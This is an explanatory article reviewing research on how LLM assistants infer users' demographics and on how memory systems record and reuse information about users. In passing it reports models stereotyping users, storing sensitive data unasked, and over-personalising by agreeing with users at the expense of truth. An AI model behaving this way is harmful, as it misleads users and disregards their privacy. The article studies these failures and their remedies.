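Neplenbroek and colleagues used the probes to change the models' guesses as well as read them. Their method, called steering, adds a multiple of the probe's weights for the desired group to the activations in several layers:

New activations = old activations + N × weights for the desired group

Steering pushes the activations in the direction that the probe associates with a group. When the researchers steered towards the group that users had stated, that group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups this was true in every conversation. The models also mentioned the stated group more often in their answers. When the steering strength N was too high, the answers broke down until they consisted only of the group's name.

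Steering did not work for users who hadn't stated their identity. Pushing the activations towards "no information" generally made the stereotyped group appear more often in answers to the indirect questions. The "no information" weights came from introductions that mentioned no identity, so they may have represented only that the user hadn't stated one, and steering with them may not have removed a guess the model formed later.

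The successful result is also less useful than it seems, because an application that knows a user's stated gender could remind the model of it. A man who asks about clothing design probably doesn't want the assistant to keep mentioning that he is a man. A better measure of success would be whether he gets the same answers as other people who ask for the same thing.

### Do names, labels and conversation history have the same effect?

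Most studies of stereotyping use one kind of cue, such as names, and attribute the result to gender or race. Two studies from January 2026 tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether conduct by an employer or someone else was illegal. They chose cases where the user's race and gender shouldn't affect the answer. They signalled race through first names, African American English, real people's earlier conversations or a plain statement such as "User is a Black male".

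For each prompt, the researchers measured how much adding a cue changed the model's answer. They then compared cues by their pattern of changes across prompts. Different lists of Black-associated names produced almost identical patterns, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was 0.84 between names and explicit labels, but only about 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. The kind of cue mattered more than the race it was meant to signal. Black and White users signalled by the same kind of cue got more similar changes (0.98) than users of the same race signalled by different kinds (0.66).

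The direction of the gap between groups also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Black users got better outcomes with one kind of cue and White users did with another. The same was true of men and women. Researchers who used only one kind of cue would have found a different direction from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right. Also, with millions of prompts, even a very small gap can be statistically clear. But a claim that a model favours one race should at least hold when researchers change how they signal the user's race.

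This is partly because models often failed to recognise the intended group. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 correctly identified 99.3% of users explicitly labelled Black, between 8.6% and 35.6% of those with Black-associated names, and fewer than 2% of those whose race was signalled only by their conversation history. The race the model inferred generally predicted its answers better than the race the researchers had tried to signal. When GPT-5.2 inferred that a user was Black, it recommended a salary about $1,239 higher than when it inferred that the user was White.

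Cues also change the text in ways unrelated to identity. An earlier conversation makes the prompt longer, and dialect changes its grammar. OLMo never inferred that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. OLMo may have been responding to the wording alone. If so, the changes could still be unfair to people who write that way, but correcting the model's inference about their race wouldn't help them.

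The other study, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), compared six cues across seven models and more than ten million responses. It covered age as well as gender and race, and its tasks included answering medical questions, giving salary advice, judging who was at fault in a quarrel and writing about political issues. The researchers checked whether answers differed significantly between groups for each of 24 combinations of task and attribute.

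| Cue | Combinations with a significant difference |
| --- | --- |
| Name in the system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation) | 1 of 24 |
| Real person's conversation history | 9 of 24 |
| Group stated in the user's own message | 20 of 24 |

When prompts explicitly labeled users, models advised older users to see a doctor over ten percentage points more often, although doctors had checked that the right answer didn't depend on such attributes. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat a stated identity as a sign that the user wants it taken into account. This assumption is sensible when a student says "keep in mind, I am Black", but less so when a researcher adds a label to a question about overtime pay.

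Conversation history produced differences between groups in nine cases, and at least one other cue produced the same differences in only two of them. On the quarrels and the political writing, the gap between Black and White users often reversed when explicit labels were used instead of conversation histories.

Weeber and colleagues also report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, which seems to conflict with the much lower figures from Tonneau and colleagues. This is probably because Weeber's team correlated the answers themselves instead of the changes from a baseline. A question about chest pain will get a "yes" and one about a paper cut a "no" whatever the cue, so the answers are highly correlated even if the small differences between groups are inconsistent.

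A test that uses only names can miss stereotyping that a conversation history would trigger, and one that uses only explicit labels can overstate how much an assistant stereotypes people who never state their identity. Testing one kind of cue is still informative about that cue, so a developer whose assistant stores users' names has good reason to test names.

### How often does it happen in ordinary use?

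OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a user's name changes a chatbot's answers. "First-person fairness" means fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to someone it is assessing, such as a job applicant. The study took the first messages from real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the users had different names. The analysis covered 1.1 million prompts and six models.

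GPT-4o compared pairs of answers, one for a name associated with women and one for a name associated with men, without knowing which was which. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Chance alone can produce such pairs. Suppose a model reads "ECE" as an education course half the time and an engineering course half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, but in another 25% it will be the other way round. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

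Net rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs

In this example, the net rate is zero. On a random sample of real requests, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model. It was higher for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of answers by gender or race.

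Reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model towards preferred responses, seems to have reduced stereotyping. Eloundou and colleagues compared versions of four models from before and after this stage, and the final versions had net rates roughly 3 to 12 times lower on the tasks examined.

GPT-4o's judgements of gender stereotypes correlated strongly with people's (0.86). Its judgements about race were less reliable, with correlations ranging from 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names to 0.75 for Asian and White names, so the low figures for racial stereotypes are weaker evidence.

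OpenAI still uses a version of this test. Its April 2026 safety report for GPT-5.5 describes more than 600 prompts chosen because GPT-4o-mini had often given biased answers to them. In these prompts, the user gives a name and then asks for something like a fairy tale. GPT-5.5 scored 0.0112, where lower is better, compared with 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.00997 for GPT-5.2 and 0.0088 for GPT-5.4. These differences are too small to show a clear trend. OpenAI ran the test again for GPT-5.6 in July.

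OpenAI divides the raw score by ten because it considers the prompts about ten times harder than ordinary requests. GPT-5.5's raw score was therefore about 0.11, and even the adjusted figure is more than ten times the 0.1% limit from the 2024 study. This doesn't show that newer models are worse, because the prompts were deliberately chosen to be difficult and dividing by ten is only a rough correction.

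The tests measure different things, but putting their results side by side shows how much the choice of requests and cues matters.

| Test | Cue | Requests | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Name | Random real requests | Net rate of harmful gender stereotypes below 0.1% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Name | Selected for high bias in an older model | Score of about 0.11 before the adjustment |
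| Weeber and colleagues | Stated age | Medical questions | Advice to seek care over 10 points more often for older users |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues, Gemma | Items that clash with the stated gender | Requests where gender is relevant | Stereotyped gender in 8 to 26 points more answers |

Most real requests leave little room for a stereotype, since the answer to a sum or a spreadsheet problem is the same for everyone. Constructed tests consist mainly of requests that do leave room. Stereotyping can therefore be a real problem for someone who often asks for stories or career advice, even when the average rate is low. A low rate can also produce many cases across a large number of requests. At a net rate of 0.1%, every million pairs would include 1,000 more stereotyped pairs than reversed ones.

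The 0.1% figure is also based on names, which had the weakest effect in Weeber and colleagues' comparison when they appeared in the system prompt. At the time of the 2024 study, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats, while any long conversation contains other cues. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that information other than names probably affects fairness too, and that the study focused on English, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The result is good evidence that a name alone rarely led to a harmful gender stereotype in ordinary use, but it doesn't measure the overall rate of stereotyping.

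There is less evidence about how a model's guesses about users' traits affect those users. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied the effects of personalised models over time, but instructed the models not to speculate about participants' attributes. It describes the effect of such guesses on users as an important gap in the research.

### What can reduce stereotyped answers?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore identity. This suits questions such as Ashley and Brian's, where only the job and their qualifications are relevant. But deleting a name isn't enough, because the model can still rely on other clues.

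An assistant that ignores users' identities can also end up giving everyone the answers it would give one group. In Kantharuban and colleagues' study, White users got similar recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, while other users had to say more about themselves to get recommendations that reflected their race. An assistant that ignores race might never mention historically Black colleges to a Black student who would like to consider them. It could avoid this by including a wider range of universities in everyone's list.

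Ignoring a user's identity can be dangerous in medicine. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea may not be an emergency for most men but can be signs of a heart attack in many women. An assistant that disregarded a woman's sex could fail to send her to hospital. Cultural and religious needs can also matter. If a user says she keeps kosher, a weekly dinner plan that doesn't account for this is useless to her, but it would be a mistake to infer that she keeps kosher from her surname.

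When an assistant isn't sure whether a user's identity matters, it can ask, usually about what the user needs rather than which group they belong to. "Would you like to live near a particular community?" is more useful than "What is your race?", because two people of the same race may want different things. If a user describes urgent symptoms, the assistant should give advice without waiting for an answer. When it doesn't know the user's sex, it can include the warning that applies to women.

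Kantharuban and colleagues argue that assistants should at least disclose when a user's identity has influenced an answer. Their results show why a model's own account of that influence isn't enough. An application could instead generate the answer again without the suspected cue and compare the two. One comparison would be unreliable, because a model can give different answers to the same request by chance. Repeating the comparison many times would be slow and expensive, so developers could do this more easily in testing than in every conversation.

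Letting users inspect and correct an assistant's guesses about them gives them more control. Chen and colleagues proposed a dashboard for this in 2024, and trained probes that could read a model's assumptions about a user and steer them. If a man saw that the assistant had classified him as a woman, he could correct it. But a dashboard that relied on the probes from Neplenbroek and colleagues' study might show many adults that the assistant had classified them as children. Users could waste time correcting guesses that had no effect on their answers, and the dashboard would never show OLMo's response to dialect, because that involved no detectable guess about race.

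A user's correction also has to change the assistant's answers, and steering is one way to do this once the user has stated who they are. Users who would rather not say should be able to choose "don't use my gender" as easily as "male" or "female". Steering towards "no information" didn't make that option work in the models tested, so before offering it as a reliable control, developers would have to test the models' answers with several kinds of gender cue.

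## What should an assistant remember, and when should it use it?

An assistant may save a guess about a user and use it long after the conversation it came from. Suppose a man asks once for bands like Nirvana. Two months later, when he asks for music to help him sleep, his assistant may still have the note "likes Nirvana" and use it to choose the music.

### How memory works

Most systems that keep written notes about a user work in four steps:

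1. **Extract.** A language model picks out information from a conversation that might be useful later and writes it as a short statement.
2. **Store.** The system saves the statement, often with an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It may also merge the statement with older ones.
3. **Retrieve.** When the user makes a new request, the system computes an embedding for it and finds the stored statements with the most similar embeddings.
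4. **Insert.** The system copies those statements into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers.

A saved note can affect an answer only if the system retrieves it and adds it to the prompt. Once there, it can affect the answer even if it is irrelevant. Saving a note doesn't change the model itself.

Extraction is hard because an assistant has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what the user will ask next. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes this problem for Claude. Claude also uses a process called "dreaming" to organise its memory and correct mistakes.

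Retrieval has a different weakness, because similar embeddings show that two texts are about similar things, but not that one should affect the answer to the other. A request for "music to help me sleep" is close to the note "likes music with a strong rhythm" because both are about music. A system that always retrieves the nine closest notes will do so even when none of them is useful.

Some systems avoid retrieval by putting the user's whole history in the prompt. Others link facts in a graph, or let the model manage its own notes.

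### What ChatGPT wrote down about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users, who had obtained their data from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated it. In conversations that produced any memories, ChatGPT saved one after about 9% of the user's messages.

ChatGPT created 96% of these memories without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", so they could have missed requests like "from now on, use metric units". But even if they missed as many requests as they found, ChatGPT would still have created 92% of the memories without one.

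Personal data, as the law defines it, appeared in 28% of the memories. Only 7% contained data from the law's more sensitive categories, such as health, but 35% of participants had at least one memory containing health information. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT shouldn't store sensitive information unless the user asked. These percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

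The study also found psychological information in 52% of the memories. Some of it was intimate, such as a note that a user feared failure when making career decisions. But 73% of these memories, or about 38% of all the memories, recorded a "desire", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. This is the kind of information a memory system is supposed to keep.

Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's history, which included memories ChatGPT had already written. The overlap fell to 63% when they compared each memory only with the user's own messages in the same conversation. They describe the 84% figure as the share of memories directly grounded in what users said, but a memory can reuse someone's words and still misrepresent them.

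A second test is a better guide. GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history, and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o had no access to.

In one of the weakly supported memories, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana" after a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana". The memory is probably true, since most people who ask for bands like Nirvana enjoy Nirvana too. But the user could have been making a playlist for his brother, and the assistant can't reconsider its inference later because the memory doesn't include the original request.

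ChatGPT's memory has changed since the study. The memories in the study were separate statements in a list, which OpenAI says could become outdated. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, also called dreaming, that draws on past chats. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, reported a major upgrade to this process in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the upgrade was meant to address outdated or wrong memories and to work for hundreds of millions of users over several years.

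The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes how ChatGPT now writes a prose profile with sections on subjects such as work, hobbies and travel. ChatGPT updates the profile without being asked. The study's percentages therefore don't describe the current system, and nobody has published a comparable study of the new profiles. A profile could give a fuller picture than a list, but merging many conversations into a paragraph may make it harder to tell which conversation a claim came from.

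### What should a memory entry record?

The entry "User likes Nirvana" leaves out almost everything an assistant would need to use it well. The table shows what a fuller entry might contain, though its date and confidence are invented.

| Field | Example | What the assistant can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement | Probably likes Nirvana | Suggest similar music |
| Source | Inferred from "Give me bands like Nirvana" | Withdraw the statement if he says the list was for his brother |
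| Date | 4 March 2026 | Trust the statement less as it gets older |
| Confidence | 70% | Decide whether to rely on it or ask |
| Context | Choosing music to listen to while awake | Leave it out when he wants to sleep |

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) introduces a research tool that records several of these things. In the paper's example, a woman asks for help with a sick note, mentions that her fever is back and says she can still send a client some work that night. The tool infers with 78% confidence that she may feel pressure to work while ill, and links the inference to the messages it came from.

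A memory, such as "has a fever again", restates something the user said, while an inference, such as "feels pressure to work", is a further claim that could be wrong even if every memory behind it is right. Each stored entry should therefore show whether the user stated the information or the assistant inferred it.

Recording the source also stops an assistant from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose one request raises its confidence that the man likes Nirvana from 50% to 70%. A month later, it reads its own note and writes another saying that he enjoys 1990s rock bands such as Nirvana. If it treats the two notes as independent evidence, its confidence rises to about 84%, although he has said nothing new. This may happen in practice too. Dash and colleagues found that overlap with the user's history rose from 70% to 84% when they included memories from earlier conversations, and they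 suggest that old memories may influence new ones.

A system that stores lasting preferences must decide how much evidence to require. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for this when it built simulated users from social media records. An explicit action, such as a "like", counted for one point, and an implicit one, such as lingering on a post, counted for half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points if the evidence was explicit and 50 if it was implicit, while a short-term interest needed three.

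An assistant couldn't use these thresholds unchanged. The simulated users each had more than 4,000 recorded events in 30 days, whereas someone may mention a favourite band once a year. A plain statement is also much stronger evidence than a "like". But it makes sense to require more evidence for a lasting preference than for a temporary one. By that rule, the request for bands like Nirvana would justify a note for the current conversation but not a permanent claim about the man's taste.

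### Storing a preference as a direction inside the model

Some preferences are hard to write down. A student might often ask for missing steps in a proof without saying, or even noticing, that she prefers formal arguments to intuitive ones. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) tried to capture such preferences from how a model's replies change after feedback.

In the version that worked best, UPSHIFT records the model's activations for its first reply in a conversation and for its last reply, after the user has asked for changes. It averages the activations over each reply and subtracts the first average from the last. It then averages these differences over many conversations with the same user:

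Preference direction = average of (activations for last reply − activations for first reply)

If the student asks for missing steps in conversations about many subjects, the effects of the subjects should mostly cancel out, leaving the effect of her repeated request. When she asks something new, the system adds a multiple of this direction to the model's activations. Researchers used the same kind of steering to change models' guesses about gender, but here the direction comes from one person's feedback. The model's weights don't change, and the old conversations don't have to be in the prompt.

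Wang and colleagues tested UPSHIFT on 40 simulated users, each with 60 past conversations, using questions on new topics. A language model that had read each user's profile compared the steered answers with ordinary ones, and its choices were converted into Elo ratings. Steering raised the rating from 1364 to 1605 for Qwen3-8B and from 1342 to 1592 for Qwen3-32B. A 240-point gap corresponds to being preferred about 80% of the time.

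Much of this gain may not have come from personalization. Steering with a user's own direction beat steering with other users' directions by only 32 to 105 points, and a 105-point lead corresponds to winning about 65% of the time. Many of the simulated users probably asked for similar improvements, so anyone's direction would have helped. The comparison also covered only five users.

The simulated users were based on public LinkedIn profiles, which describe people's careers but not how they like their answers. The language models playing and judging these users had to guess those preferences from the users' backgrounds. UPSHIFT may therefore have partly learned a model's assumptions about what an accountant or a nurse would want.

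A preference direction also can't include a condition. If the student wants full proofs for her coursework and short answers at her job, the two kinds of feedback may partly cancel, as opposite tastes do in a single user vector. She can't read the direction to see what is wrong, and developers may have to recompute it whenever they update the model. A written note such as "wants every step in proofs for her coursework" has none of these problems. Directions look more promising for general style than for facts or anything that depends on the situation.

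### Do people prefer answers that use their memories?

Even an accurate memory can make an answer worse. An engineer who once asked for explanations suited to his profession may now want a general overview, and an answer written for an engineer would be too narrow.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people preferred answers that drew on information about them. The 87 participants built profiles from their own ChatGPT accounts, added recent events from their lives and supplied requests they had made. For each request, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer using nine retrieved memories and another using none. Participants saw the two side by side and said which they would rather receive.

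| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative: use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary: use them where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive: use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The study had 821 usable judgments in total, so the gaps of about three points in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The gap of almost 15 points under aggressive personalisation is harder to attribute to chance.

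The results also depended on the model. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answers with memory by 48.1% to 36.5% when Claude wrote them and by 44.1% to 34.9% when GPT did. With Gemini, they preferred the answers without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%. The nearly even overall result for ordinary instructions therefore combines two models that seemed to benefit from memory with one that did much worse with it.

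These figures don't show how often memory helps or hurts in everyday use. For each participant, a language model picked the 15 pairs, out of about 100, in which memory had made the most substantial difference. A random sample would have included more pairs that were nearly identical.

People's judgments were also inconsistent. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later and chose the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

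Automatic judges favoured answers that used memory far more than the participants did. In the 291 comparisons where participants had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, and Skywork, a reward model, chose it 81% of the time when given the memories. GPT-5.2 agreed with participants in 58% of cases, barely more than the 55% expected from always choosing the answer without memory. A developer who used such a judge to improve an assistant would probably make it personalise its answers more than users want.

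The researchers trained their own model to predict participants' choices, and it was right 72.8% of the time. It took into account whether the memories were relevant and whether the answer assumed too much about the person, but headings and length influenced its predictions most. An assistant trained to score well on this model might learn to write longer answers with more headings instead of using memories more carefully.

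### Why assistants use memories too much

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for three kinds of over-personalisation: bringing up memories irrelevant to the question, agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth, and repeating the same personal details across different questions. Its 1,700 test items are based on long conversation histories.

Every memory system made these problems worse, lowering the overall score by 26% to 61% compared with the same model without memory. The comparison is a little unfair, since a model that knows nothing about a user can hardly mention irrelevant facts about them. But models with memory did mention irrelevant facts often. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, where the model without memory scored nearly 100%, GPT-4o-mini fell to 78% with simple retrieval and 38% with MemU, a more elaborate system that summarises memories.

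Part of the cause was that the systems retrieved many notes even when a question was unrelated to anything the user had discussed. A stricter similarity threshold would remove some of these notes, but it wouldn't help with the benchmark's "baiting" questions, which sound related to the user's interests but aren't about the user. The notes MemU retrieved for these questions had an average similarity of around 80%.

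The other part was how the models used the notes. Per word, they gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question. (Attention is how a language model weighs earlier text as it writes.) High attention doesn't prove that a memory changed the answer, but it fits the behaviour Hu and colleagues observed. Models with memory also used more agreeable language and gave more similar answers to different questions.

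Attempts to fix the problem after retrieval had limited success. Some methods, such as reminding the model to check whether each memory was relevant, improved the over-personalisation score by up to 20% but reduced performance on a factual recall test by up to 8.5%. Others did not reduce recall but improved the over-personalisation score by at most 6.7%.

The models in this test are now old, and the effect of memory may depend on the model. Jiang and colleagues found that adding a memory system increased over-personalisation in some models and reduced it in others.

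### Ignore, support or dominate

A memory can be relevant without deciding the whole answer, so an assistant needs more options than using it or leaving it out. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* uses a scheme in which the assistant can ignore a preference, let it support the answer or let it dominate the answer. The table applies this scheme to a man who likes music with a strong rhythm.

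| Request | Best use of the preference | Good answer | Possible mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audio to help him sleep | Ignore | Rain sounds or slow piano | Fast tracks that keep him awake |
| Music for a dinner party | Support | A varied playlist with some rhythmic tracks | Nothing but his favourite style |
| A playlist for his morning run | Dominate | Tracks with a strong rhythm | A general mix that he has to sort through |

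The models in that study were especially bad at recognising when to ignore a preference. People recognised this in 86% of the cases where a preference should have had no effect, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1 and 12% for GPT-5. The paper suggests that more capable models are worse at this, but the evidence is mixed, since the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored only 6%. Newer models can label preferences far more accurately, but they may still use one they have correctly labelled as unsuitable, as the test with formal messages showed.

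One remedy is to have the model infer why the user phrased the request that way. As an invented example, suppose the man wants a strong rhythm in 70% of his music requests, and he mentions sleep in 1% of those requests and 30% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that he wants a strong rhythm after he mentions sleep is 0.007 / (0.007 + 0.09), or about 7%. A system that only compares embeddings would retrieve his usual preference without accounting for the mention of sleep.

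The researchers used this idea to build RP-Reasoner, a method that resolved nearly 80% of the bad cases they had collected from a commercial assistant. That is encouraging, but fixing known mistakes doesn't show how many good answers the method might make worse.

### When a model knows a preference but doesn't act on it

An assistant that becomes too cautious about using memories may fail to use a relevant one. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with an email that mentions a peanut allergy. The assistant stores the allergy correctly, but when the user asks for a Thai dish in a later conversation, it recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

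They tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of simulated users. For each preference, a "Know" test asked about it directly, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" A separate "Act" test gave the system a task that the preference should affect, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it. They then calculated:

Utilisation rate = preferences that passed both tests / preferences that passed the Know test

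Even the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history in its prompt, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. Health and therapy preferences had the lowest rates of use, although ignoring them could do the most harm.

How users had expressed a preference also mattered. Claude could recall it 99% of the time when they had stated it outright, but 49% of the time when it had come up only in passing, such as in an email they wanted to polish. People often reveal allergies and illnesses this way.

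GPT-4o-mini's utilisation rate was 16% when it was given the whole history and 55% when it used Mem0, a system that stores single facts. On OP-Bench, GPT-4o-mini scored 83 without any memory and 46 with Mem0. The baselines differ, but together the results suggest that making memories more prominent leads a model to use them more, whether or not it should.

A single instruction to use memories more or less will therefore tend to replace one mistake with the other. A better rule takes into account what is at stake. Let p be the chance that a memory is true and applies to the request. Suppose using it gains B if it does apply and loses C if it doesn't. Using it is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

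Use the memory if p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a chess analogy would slightly help someone who wants one (B = 1) and annoy someone who doesn't (C = 2). The assistant should use the analogy only if it is more than 67% sure the user wants one. For a peanut allergy, B might be 200, because using the memory could prevent a serious reaction, and C might be 2, because the user would only miss a dish they could have eaten. The assistant should then leave out the peanuts if there is more than a 1% chance that the allergy is real and relevant.

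Similarity-based retrieval doesn't account for these stakes. A designer could put serious safety information in every prompt, including information filed under a different role. Models would still need training or testing to make sure they act on it. The assistant can often use such information without mentioning it. For example, it can suggest a dish without peanuts and mention the user's allergy only if the user needs to know why.

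### Which inferences do users accept?

Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to rate 215 inferences that a research tool drew from their chat histories. Participants were mostly curious, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

The averages don't describe a typical inference, because participants chose half of the inferences for standing out and the tool selected the other half for being sensitive. Nearly all the participants were also experienced with AI, and they were looking at a research tool's results, not at what ChatGPT had stored about them.

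People were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, rating their comfort at 1.7 on average, compared with 3.2 for intrusive inferences that didn't surprise them. Part of the discomfort seemed to come from not understanding how the system could have known.

Accuracy alone didn't make an inference acceptable. Participants rated 166 of the inferences as accurate but thought 23 of these weren't useful for the system to know. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Others objected to accurate inferences about gender identity or unpublished research.

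Some inferences were wrong. One participant had pasted a job advert into a chat, and the tool treated a detail in it as a fact about that participant. The tool also inferred a habit from another person's single request, and she wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time." Recording the source of each inference would help with both mistakes, because the user could see where the claim came from and correct it.

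Participants' comfort with an inference being used depended heavily on who would use it. Average comfort was 3.75 for the AI company using it to improve their conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that would act on their behalf. Many reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the AI company but not with the others. Participants were also more willing to share inferences about their interests than about their relationships.

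Participants wanted to correct or remove false inferences, restrict the use of true but private ones, and let temporary ones expire. Some also wanted to approve each transfer to another company. A single on/off switch for memory can't do all of this. But asking users to approve every new inference would quickly become tiresome, so an assistant should ask only about those that are sensitive, uncertain or likely to affect many answers.

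According to OpenAI, ChatGPT currently has a summary page that shows the main information it has stored about a user. The user can add or update information and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when. However, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that users can't see everything the system has stored. This means they can't correct a claim they don't know about.

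Deleting a claim about a user may not be enough. If a man removes "likes Nirvana" but the conversation it came from remains, a background process could reread that conversation and draw the same conclusion. The system should record that he rejected the claim, along with his reason if he gave one, and check that record before writing anything new about his taste in music.
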